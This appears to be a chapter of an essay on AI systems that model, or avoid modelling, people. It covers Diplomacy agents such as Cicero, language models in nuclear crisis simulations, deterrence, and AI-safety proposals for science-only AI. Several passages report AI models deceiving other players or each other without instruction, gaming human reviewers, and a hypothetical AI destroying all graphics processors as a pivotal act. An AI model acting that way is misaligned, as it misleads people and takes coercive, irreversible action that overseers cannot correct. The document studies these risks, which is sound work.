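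Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that people would probably prevent the rapid warming that could follow a sudden end to solar geoengineering. A break of a few months would do little harm, many countries would have a strong reason to restart the flights, and spare aircraft would be cheap compared with the damage. A planned end could also be gradual. These points are sensible, but they are mostly predictions about governments. If the yearly chance of a lasting breakdown were 0.5%, the programme would have about a 61% chance of surviving for a century, compared with about 37% if the yearly chance were 1%. A planner would struggle to tell these two rates apart from experience, yet the difference might decide whether the plan is worth starting. How long the programme must last also depends on how fast people cut emissions, and some fear that they would cut them more slowly once the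 planet felt cooler.

The science also has gaps, including a factor-of-two disagreement about basic aerosol physics. Roberts interviewed Dakota Gruener, whose organisation Reflective maps these gaps. An AI system could help with the physics without modelling anyone, but small experiments in this field have quickly met opposition. In 2021 Harvard researchers wanted to fly a balloon in Sweden to test equipment, without releasing any particles. After objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

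POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing by the UK Parliament's science office, puts worldwide funding for this research at about $340 million from 2007 to 2025, with more than $60 million coming from commercial or philanthropic sources in 2025. The British government opposes deployment but is paying for research that includes five small outdoor experiments. In 2025, Florida made it a crime to release substances to change the weather or the amount of sunlight. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports on a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders.

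POST notes that no binding international framework deals specifically with solar geoengineering research. Countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to a moratorium on geoengineering in 2010, but it isn't legally binding, and the United States never joined the convention. Church (2026), in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, reports that the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment in April 2026. In May, a working paper from the UN Environment Programme found that the science doesn't support the technology as a viable climate solution, but called for more research. Church, who campaigns against geoengineering, thinks research will make deployment seem normal. African ministers have backed the permanent ban proposed by the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement initiative, and support is growing among small Pacific island states.

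Supporters of research reply that a government facing a climate emergency might deploy the technology anyway, and would do so more safely if it understood the risks. The disagreement is mainly about what people will do with the knowledge. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) offers policymakers four scenarios for 2036 in which they may have to decide on stratospheric aerosol injection.

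An AI system told to hold down the global temperature at the lowest cost might well choose solar geoengineering, because it is cheap and needs so few people to agree. The system could use physics alone to work out how many particles aircraft should release, and might then have to convince only one government. If its objective counted only temperature and cost, it would consider other countries' objections only if they threatened to stop the flights.

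## War and diplomacy: what games and crisis simulations show

Unlike most plans for medicine or energy, a plan to win or prevent a war faces an opponent who will try to predict and exploit it. In one kind of game, a planner can handle such an opponent without any model of people, even though this might seem to be where it needs its best one.

### When a planner can ignore its opponent

In *matching pennies*, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One wins a dollar if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. This is a *zero-sum* game, since one player's gain is always the other's loss. If the opponent shows heads with probability *q* and the planner picks at random, the chance of a match is

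½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½.

A planner that chooses between its two options at random, with equal probability, guarantees itself an average payoff equal to the *value* of the game, here zero, whatever the opponent's habits or skill. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a guarantee of this kind exists for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options.

A model of how people behave can still help a planner win more. If the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, a matcher who knows this can always play heads and gain 20 cents a round on average. But always playing heads is also a habit, which the opponent can exploit.

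Suppose two drivers meet on a road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and crash otherwise. Everyone keeping left and everyone keeping right are both stable outcomes, or *equilibria*. A planner that doesn't know the local convention has to guess, and fails half the time. More computing power doesn't help, because the rules of the game don't determine which convention people follow, but the planner could find out by briefly watching the traffic.

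Like the climate negotiations described earlier, war is a general-sum game, because both sides can usually gain from avoiding destruction. Von Neumann's guarantee also fails in games with more than two players, even if their scores always add up to the same total. Two players can then gain at a third's expense, but only if they coordinate.

### Diplomacy agents trained without human data

Researchers have studied this problem with *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players command the European powers just before the First World War. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. An attack often needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player, and the supporting order must name the exact move it supports. Players therefore need allies, although only one can win. They negotiate in private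 between turns, and no promise is binding. A variant called *no-press* does not allow negotiation.

When nobody wins outright, a player's score is usually the square of their supply centre count, divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. Seven equally good players would average 1/7, or 14.3%.

*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trained a neural network called DipNet to imitate the moves in more than 150,000 human games. DORA, the program in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), instead started with random play and learned only by playing against itself. One network learned to evaluate positions and another to propose moves. On each turn, DORA searched for an equilibrium among the proposed moves, then trained both networks on the result. Because a player may have more than 10²⁰ legal moves in a turn, DORA also made small changes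 to promising moves to find good ones that the second network had missed.

In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand as much as they liked. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. These results fit the theory, but another program that the researchers trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90% of the time. Von Neumann's guarantee holds for an exact equilibrium strategy, and DORA had learned only an approximation.

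The results were very different with seven players. The researchers tested one copy of a program against six copies of another. One of the programs was SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which run played alone |
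| A version of the method that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA was clearly not a weak player, since SearchBot did terribly against six copies of it. The third row shows the problem best, because the two programs had trained the same way from different random starting points, yet could not play well with each other. Each had apparently learned conventions that only its own copies shared, like drivers from countries that use opposite sides of the road.

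### Adding a model of human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined self-play with a human model in an agent called Diplodocus. They started with a network that imitates people and gives the probability τ(*a*) that a human would make the move *a*. They then assumed that players want a high score but tend to stay close to human habits, so that each chooses a strategy π to maximise

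*u*(π) − λ*D*(π‖τ).

Here *u* is the expected score, *D* measures how far π departs from human habits, and λ sets how much weight that departure gets. If the other players' strategies are fixed, the best choice is to play each move *a* with probability proportional to τ(*a*)e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where *Q*(*a*) is the move's expected score.

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, although B would score 0.1 more. The formula predicts that a player will choose B about 11% of the time if λ is 1, 23% if λ is 0.1, and almost always if λ is 0.01. The smaller λ is, the more the formula describes a player who calculates rather than follows habit.

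Diplodocus used a range of λ values to predict the other players' moves, because people differ, but a very small λ to choose its own. The researchers tested two versions of it, along with DORA and BRBot, a program trained to beat the imitation network, in a tournament of 200 no-press games. Each program played 50 games, each time against six anonymous humans. The 62 human players ranged from beginners to experts.

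| Program | What it assumed about other players | Average score | Rank among 43 players with at least five games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | A mixture of habit and calculation | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with less weight on habit for some players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | They play exactly like the imitation network | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | They play like DORA | 13% | 32 |

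The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the tournament doesn't prove Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even than BRBot. The evidence that Diplodocus-High is better than DORA is much stronger, because the 14-point gap between them is nearly three standard errors. DORA was roughly average in the seven-player game, although its algorithm had beaten top players in a two-player game.

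The model of human play that improved the results was fairly simple. It described how people in general play, with some allowance for variation, and contained nothing about the six particular people in the game.

### Cicero

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, also had to negotiate. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained its language model on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games, as they describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. They then entered Cicero in an online league without telling its opponents in advance which games included an AI. Over 40 games, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

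Cicero predicted each opponent in several steps:

1. An imitation network estimated the person's likely moves from the board and from that person's private conversation with Cicero.
2. Cicero adjusted the estimate towards moves that would benefit the person, using the same kind of formula as Diplodocus.
3. It allowed for what the person could know. For example, it did not expect the victim of a secret plan to prepare for it.
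4. It then chose its own best response to the combined predictions, with a slight preference for moves that fitted what it had said.

If someone promised to do something against their own interests, the second step lowered Cicero's estimate of how likely they were to do it. Cicero had no separate component for detecting lies.

In one example, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85% confidence that the English fleet will leave the Channel, and withdraws its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust Cicero, Cicero expects an attack about 90% of the time and keeps its defences in place. If England agrees but also asks Cicero to move its armies out of two territories, Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies in place.

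Cicero modeled particular individuals, but only shallowly. It predicted how a conversation would affect the current turn, but not how breaking a promise might damage a relationship later in the game.

Cicero also used its predictions to influence people. Before writing to a player, it looked for the plausible move by that player that would help Cicero most, and wrote a message to suit that move. A filter then predicted how each draft would affect the other players' moves, and removed drafts that would lower Cicero's expected score. In the terms used earlier, Cicero had a control incentive over its opponents' moves.

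### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They designed it to base each message on the moves it planned to make at the time, and they trained the model that links messages to moves on messages that appeared truthful.

Peter Park and colleagues disputed this description in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In one example, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany that Germany would move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend England there.

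Cicero could mislead players into losing territory without having an explicit goal of deceiving them. It recalculated its plans after every message it sent or received, so it could make a promise that matched its current plan and then abandon it without telling anyone. In a test, a filter for messages that contradicted its plans caught only about 65% of them. Another filter, which protected its expected score, also tended to remove messages that would warn a victim.

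In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure deception and persuasion by Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy. They counted a *broken commitment* whenever a player promised a move and then left it out of their final orders, even if the player had changed their mind. They also asked people to mark messages they considered lies. In two dozen games with humans, Cicero won nearly every time, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, and people could reliably identify it as an AI.

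In a separate experiment, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero and let only three of the seven copies in each game send messages. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, and the true effect could easily have been zero, whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Copies of Cicero may respond to messages differently from people, so the experiment doesn't show how much talking helped in the games with people. But the two sets of results suggest that Cicero won mainly by predicting people and choosing good moves, and that changing their minds helped only a little.

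Cicero needed special training on Diplomacy conversations, but later language models can play without it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiation, with no extra training. Larger models did best, but small ones could play adequately. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested the basic skills of models such as GPT-4o and o1 against passive opponents without negotiation, and also tested the models in games with two to five active agents. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model for the no-press game. The model averaged 23.0% against a pool of other programs that included Cicero, with none of the programs using its usual search for an equilibrium.

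DORA also did very well among copies of itself, which is a reason for caution about results against other programs. Language models probably have less trouble with human conventions because they learn from text that people wrote, so they start with a model of people that DORA's designers deliberately left out.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models govern eight fictional nations, choosing among actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in some runs, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

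Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis loosely based on the early Cold War. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides acted at once, choosing from 30 options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell when this had happened.

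At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times, twice because an accident had escalated a less extreme nuclear action. Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from minimal to complete surrender, and no model chose one, even when losing badly.

The models predicted each other fairly well in games without a deadline. On a scale where all-out nuclear war counts as 1,000, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But these predictions could fail badly when circumstances changed. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four against the other models, but it won six out of eight games with a deadline.

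In one of these games, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, and an accident turned it into all-out war. Gemini had noticed that GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced, and had predicted a conventional attack. Lucas's objection to economic forecasts applies here too. The deadline had changed GPT-5.2's reasons for holding back, so its earlier behavior was no longer a reliable basis for predicting what it would do.

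The models also misled each other. At lower levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had said it would. Payne reports that nobody had told the models to deceive, although a game with separate boxes for signals and actions somewhat encourages deception.

### What the simulations can't show about governments

The rules of Payne's game reward escalation. The side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a side that gains enough territory wins. Some scenarios also included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. Reluctance to make concessions may therefore be partly a sensible response to the scoring. A real government that won territory this way might still regard a nuclear exchange as a disaster.

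The wording of a scenario also affects what models recommend. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a study of how the language of a prompt affects nuclear advice, several models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch. All nine took part when researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them wins. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier wargame greatly reduced escalation. A tendency that disappears so easily may be a poor guide to how a model would behave in other settings, and an even poorer guide to how a government would.

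The study also had only 21 games, which Payne acknowledges are too few for statistical confidence in all of his findings. For example, Claude never chose all-out war in its 14 appearances, but if those appearances were independent, a model that chose it 19% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never choosing it in 14. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which makes the effect of the deadlines hard to isolate.

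The main problem is that there are too few real cases to check the results against, and running more games wouldn't solve it. Payne argues that simulations are useful for studying strategy only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Human wargames offer some help with this. According to Payne, Max Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, and didn't adjust properly to their opponents' characteristics. But human wargames are a limited check, because the experts know that nobody will die, and no crisis between great powers has ever ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

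A government is also made up of many people who may disagree. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, opposed it. A simulation that treats each country as a single leader leaves out such disagreements. Unlike human decision-makers, language models also have no families who might be in the target area, and their training data includes a good deal of Cold War strategy, some of which treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

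The simulations are better evidence about AI systems that might one day advise governments. They show that some models can form detailed views of an opponent and use them to deceive without being told to, and that a model's restraint in one scenario may not carry over to another. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to proliferation and arms control.

### Defences and verification

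An AI system might try to prevent war by technical means, such as missile defence, instead of advising on a crisis or mediating a dispute. Whether missile defence makes war less likely depends on how the other side sees it, even though hitting an incoming missile is a problem in physics and engineering.

Suppose a country has a shield that stops 90% of incoming missiles, and its rival has 100 missiles. If the rival fired them all, ten would get through, enough to destroy ten cities. But if the country struck first and destroyed 90 of the missiles on the ground, the rival could fire only the remaining ten, and one would get through. The shield is therefore much more useful for attacking first than for defending against a full attack, so the rival may reasonably see it as preparation for an attack. The rival can respond by building more missiles or planning to fire them sooner.

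The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, partly to avoid an arms race. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to American defences. A planner that ignored this reaction would overestimate how much safety missile defences would provide.

Verification is a stronger candidate for reducing the need to model people, because it replaces prediction with measurement, much as daily testing did at the Greek border. A government that can check whether a rival is keeping an agreement has less need to guess the rival's intentions. For example, seismometers can detect underground nuclear explosions, and an AI system could learn to distinguish these from earthquakes without any information about politics.

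Still, governments have to agree to much of this monitoring, and they can withdraw their consent. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé asked what happens after detection. Catching a violation achieves little if nobody responds, and a government thinking of cheating will try to predict whether anyone will.

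### Deterrence

As with Weinberg's hydrogen bomb, deterrence works only through an adversary's beliefs. Suppose a government would gain *G* by attacking and lose *L* if its victim retaliated. If it thinks the chance of retaliation is *p̂*, then it has no reason to attack as long as

*p̂* > *G*/*L*.

Deterrence depends on how likely the attacker thinks retaliation is, whatever the true chance. If the attacker would lose 20 times as much from retaliation as it would gain from attacking, it is deterred only if it believes the chance of retaliation is above 5%. An attacker that puts the chance at 3% is therefore not deterred even if the other country would certainly retaliate, and a bluff is enough to deter one that puts it at 10%.

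The adversary must also believe that it will be left alone if it doesn't attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, wrote about how each side's fear of a surprise attack can give the other a reason to strike first. If the adversary thinks there is a chance *q̂* of suffering an attack anyway, at a cost of *D*, the condition becomes

*p̂* > (*G* + *q̂D*)/*L*.

Suppose *G* is 1 and *L* and *D* are both 20. With *q̂* at zero, deterrence requires a *p̂* of 5%, so it holds if *p̂* is 10%. Now suppose the defender buys weapons that raise *p̂* to 14% but also make the adversary think there is a 10% chance of a surprise attack. The required *p̂* rises to 15%, and deterrence fails even though the threat of retaliation has become more credible. Real leaders don't calculate like this, so a planner would also have to know how they do decide.

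In Payne's simulation, the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and he concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. But every game began in the middle of a crisis, with one side cast as the aggressor, so the results exclude crises that deterrence would have prevented. Making an adversary back down is also probably harder than persuading it not to start.

GPT-5.2's defeats are more informative about beliefs. In the games without a deadline, it had more nuclear power than its opponents, 57% to 43%, but they expected it not to use its weapons and pushed forward. It later succeeded in games with deadlines, seemingly by surprising opponents it had failed to deter. Payne attributes this success to a change in what opponents believed, but in his own examples Claude and Gemini still expected restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 beat them.

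An AI system whose goal is to prevent war through deterrence has a control incentive over what foreign leaders believe. It could build real weapons and show them openly, or it could bluff, which may be cheaper as long as nobody finds out. It might also recommend putting retaliation under automatic control. Payne cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. Automatic control would make retaliation look more certain to an adversary, but there would be nobody like Arkhipov to object if the system mistook an accident for an attack.

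## Proposals for AI that works on science without modelling people

In Payne's crisis games, language models misled each other without being told to. One way to prevent this would be to build AI that knows too little about people to mislead them, and to use it only on problems such as protein design, where that ignorance would hardly hinder it. AI safety researchers have proposed this in several forms, mostly with far more capable systems in mind. They disagree about whether anyone could build such an AI, whether it would be safer, and whether it could do enough good to be worth building.

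### Three versions of the idea

The earliest of the three comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California. *Behaviorist genie*, a page on Arbital, a reference website he helped to set up, borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word *genie* for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. A behaviourist genie may not model any mind in more detail than an approved list of models allows. This limit applies to people (including the genie's programmers), other AIs and, to some extent, the genie itself. The list can include crude models, so a genie could perhaps use the share of parents who refuse a vaccine, but it couldn't simulate a particular parent's doubts.

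The page describes two ways to enforce the ban. In one, the genie detects when a problem starts to involve modelling a mind, and switches to an approved model. This requires a reliable way to tell when it is modelling a human, even indirectly through something that humans only partly affect. There are many such things, including the price of copper, which depends on what miners, builders and traders expect.

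In the other, programmers build the AI from algorithms they understand, stop it from improving itself, and approve each new subject before the AI models it. Arbital points out that this could take a great deal of vigilance if the AI needed approval for a new subject every second. If each check took one person five minutes, 300 people would have to be checking at any given moment.

*Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, calls for more work on safe AI that doesn't model people, because nearly all practical safety work at the time relied on learning what humans want or approve of. It doesn't propose a particular system, but it suggests choosing training data that helps avoid human models. An AI that learns in a virtual world is much less likely to pick up a model of people than one that learns from human text and video.

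Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, developed the idea into a proposal called STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these fields. They would also use transparency tools, which partly reveal what a neural network is computing, to make sure that it wasn't modelling anything else.

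Hubinger notes that a model that thinks only about science might still create another model that thinks about people while solving a problem. Developers would therefore have to prevent the model from developing any internal search for plans, or limit any such search to the immediate task. He hopes this would be easier if the model did not model people, because a system that models agents such as humans may become more like an agent itself.

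### Why a designer should not know its judges

Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate the main benefit with the example of an AI that designs a public transport system for a new city. Its developers aren't sure the AI is safe, so they first try it on invented cities, including some strange ones. The designs look sensible and come with arguments and figures in their favour. The developers then have to decide whether to trust the AI with the real city.

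Their decision should depend on how easily a bad design could look good. Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and good designs pass review 90% of the time. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about its reviewers, a bad design can pass only by luck, say 10% of the time. A design that passes then has a

0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90%

chance of being good. If the AI has learned what reviewers like, perhaps 80% of its bad designs will pass. The chance that an approved design is good then falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or 53%, so the review has told the developers almost nothing.

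An AI can produce a design that only looks good without any intention to deceive, because developers reward whatever reviewers approve of and such a design may be easier to find than one that is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past papers for an exam, which makes a high mark weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

Keeping the AI ignorant of people doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers will probably change the system and try again whenever reviewers reject a design. If a bad design has a 10% chance of passing review, a system that produces only bad designs has a 65% chance of getting at least one through in ten attempts. The essay treats this as a weaker pressure than an AI modelling its reviewers, because developers go through relatively few versions of a system, whereas the AI can use its model on every design it considers.

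The essay gives other reasons for caution. An AI that knows what people value could do more damage if a programming mistake, such as a reversed plus or minus sign, made it pursue the opposite. Good psychological knowledge would also help a faulty system hide what it was doing. Someone could blackmail an AI that cared about people by threatening to harm them. Very detailed simulations of people might also be able to suffer. These dangers are more speculative than the problem with reviews, which would arise even if the system had no goals beyond getting a good score.

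### What the task gives away

Kumar and Garrabrant also explain why their advice is hard to follow, and their own example illustrates one difficulty. A transport system is for people, so a planner that knew nothing about commuters couldn't decide where to put the stations. The developers could give it a table of how many people travel between each pair of districts, which is a human model at the level of population averages. The table needn't include anything about the officials who will review the design. The argument about reviews is therefore a better reason to withhold knowledge of the reviewers than of people in general.

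In practice, it may be hard to build a system that models passengers without also modelling officials. Officials are also people, so a system that learns how passengers weigh cost against comfort has learned something about what officials will like. Even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever chose them, and they reveal more if they stand in for a human problem.

Specifying the goal is also difficult. Without a model of what people want, the AI depends on an explicit objective, which usually leaves something out. Suppose developers tell it to minimise the average journey time. If a new layout saves 98% of passengers one minute each but adds forty minutes to each of the other passengers' journeys, the average falls by about 0.2 minutes, so the AI would recommend it. Most people would object that some districts had effectively lost their service. Developers can add a rule against this,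 but only if they anticipate the problem. A common remedy is to have the AI learn what people would object to, but this requires it to model people.

The last difficulty is putting the results to use. An AI might become superb at proving theorems or building objects atom by atom, yet it might not be obvious how to use those abilities to bring about a better future. Somebody would still have to turn goals such as ending disease into tasks that don't involve people, and then do everything those tasks left out. Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their case decisive. They conclude that developers should decide early whether to model people at all, and that any modelling of people should be done very well.

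An anonymous commenter on the behaviourist genie page is more dismissive, arguing that people would accept such a large loss of usefulness only in a very well-coordinated world, and only after all reasonable alternatives had failed. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine an AI that people can more or less control until it starts thinking about them, and believes such a system would have a deeper fault that would probably cause trouble anyway.

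### Garrabrant and Shah on whether to try

Garrabrant partly answered that second objection in a 2021 public discussion of human models with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. He agreed that an AI which models people won't necessarily start manipulating them. His main worry was that overseers couldn't tell whether it was doing so, because inside a neural network, thinking about people to help them may look very similar to thinking about people to fool them. If an AI is supposed to work only on physics, overseers can treat any thought about people as a warning sign, which is much easier than judging the purpose of such thoughts.

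He made three claims in favour of pursuing this kind of AI:

1. It is possible to build an AI that does advanced science without modelling people.
2. Such an AI may be substantially safer.
3. It may be enough to prevent a catastrophe from AI.

He thought the second claim was moderately likely and gave the third only a small chance, but he believed the combination deserved far more attention than it was getting. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about all three.

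Shah's main reply was that how much an AI models people depends largely on its task and much less on its training method. A system that sells things has to understand customers however its developers train it, while one that does physics needs to know little about anyone, even if humans give it feedback. He was happy to steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales, but thought this had little to do with choosing a training method.

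Shah accepted an exception during the conversation. Human overseers can judge an AI by its results alone or also by how it reached them. Judging the reasoning probably makes the AI safer, but it also teaches the AI a lot about what its overseers consider good reasoning. Shah guessed that this might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten while adding only about 1% to a sales system. He made these numbers up, but they are consistent with oversight adding a fixed amount of information about people. If it always adds 9 units, a physics system might go from 1 unit to 10 and a sales system from 900 to 909.

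The most useful kind of oversight also teaches a physics system the most about people. Keeping the system ignorant of people means giving up much of that oversight and letting the system discover how to reason by trial and error. Its methods might then be alien and hard to check. Garrabrant accepted this and argued that researchers should investigate both approaches because they have different risks. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

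Shah mostly agreed that a somewhat superhuman science AI would be safer without a human model, since it would have trouble deceiving people it knew nothing about. But a vastly more intelligent system with goals of its own might look for more resources in the outside world and quickly learn about the people there, after which its early ignorance would no longer protect anyone. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever.

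### Would science alone be enough?

How much a science-only AI could contribute to the goals in the earlier sections depends on the plan. It could do most of what is needed against a cancer whose patients are eager for a cure, but it could not get vaccinators into Afghan homes. Hubinger thinks a STEM AI could bring as much benefit as any other advanced AI by solving problems such as protein folding, and that it might be all some people want.

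Yudkowsky wanted instead to stop anyone from building an AI that escapes human control, and he called an action that would achieve this a *pivotal act*. In his formal definition, a pivotal act makes a large positive difference even a billion years later. He wrote that neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann hypothesis would count, because the danger from AI would remain afterwards. The behaviourist genie appealed to him because an AI that understood materials and technology but not minds might still be capable of some pivotal acts.

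His best-known illustration, from 2022, is an AI that designs microscopic machines to destroy every graphics processor (the type of chip used to train AI) in the world. He said he wasn't recommending this, and chose it to show roughly how powerful an act would have to be. He also argued that no weaker and obviously safe act would stop other developers from causing a disaster a year or so later.

Designing such machines is mostly chemistry and engineering, so it would require little or no modelling of people. But using them would affect almost everyone. Hospitals, film studios and universities would lose equipment they owned without agreeing to the plan or even hearing of it. On the scale of influence set out earlier, this is coercion. Solar geoengineering also lets a few people impose a technical change on everyone else, but it could be undone by stopping the flights that sustain it. Using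 these machines once might be enough, and the effect could not be undone in the same way.

Leaving people out of the AI's model also doesn't stop them from reacting. A government that saw its computers failing might suspect an enemy attack and retaliate. The AI would have no way to anticipate this, so its operators would have to, relying on their own judgement about something nobody had tried.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, criticised the idea of a pivotal act in 2022. He argued that if an AI company is known to plan to shut down its competitors by force, others have good reason to fear it and may race to get ahead or refuse to cooperate. He preferred that many institutions regulate dangerous AI, with governments doing any enforcement. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued the same year that AI could reduce the danger gradually by helping with safety research and demonstrating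 the risks convincingly. Both alternatives require much more knowledge of people than a pivotal act does, because regulators have to agree to rules and demonstrations have to convince people.

Hubinger also argued that a STEM AI couldn't help make later AIs follow human wishes, because its safety depends on never thinking about humans. It might still speed up the technology needed to build those AIs, and the world could then have more powerful AI without knowing any better how to control it. He suggested using a STEM AI for projects that might help with safety, such as simulating a human brain, but was not sure this would work.

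### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test these ideas because proving a theorem requires no knowledge of people. AlphaFold had already shown that an AI could do important science without modelling people. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from school olympiads after training on about 100 million computer-generated examples, with no human proofs among them.

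The systems that achieved the most were more general. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose language model that it hadn't trained specifically for the competition. The same training system had helped produce ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web for users.

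In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques*, the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and each published result took on average the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI didn't name the model, so outsiders can't check what it was trained on. But its predecessors were trained on enormous amounts of human text, and this one very likely was too.

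On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been unsolved since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's general AI model, which millions of people also use for letters and personal advice. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

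These results don't show that modelling people helps with mathematics, because human text also contains most of the world's mathematics, and a system that learns from it tends to learn about both. Shah predicted something like this in 2021, when he said that learning to reason from humans would usually be much easier than starting from nothing. His claim that the task determines how much a system models people fits the evidence less well, since the leading systems for proving theorems almost certainly have a detailed model of people even though the task doesn't require one.

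Competition helps explain why developers didn't choose a more restricted design. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars running its model on the most famous open problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Companies in such a race are unlikely to give up performance for a safety benefit that nobody has measured, as the comment beneath the genie page predicted.

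The proof-checker Lean offers another way to deal with Kumar and Garrabrant's problem. It has no preferences that an AI could learn to satisfy, so passing its check means the same thing whether or not the AI understands people. In the transport example, the equivalent would be a reviewer who couldn't be swayed by clever presentation. Laboratory tests partly serve the same purpose for drugs, because whether a drug neutralises a virus doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI is.

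The check covers only the formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper, so readers of the paper had been relying on a check of a different proof. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI said that its models might have found two different proofs.

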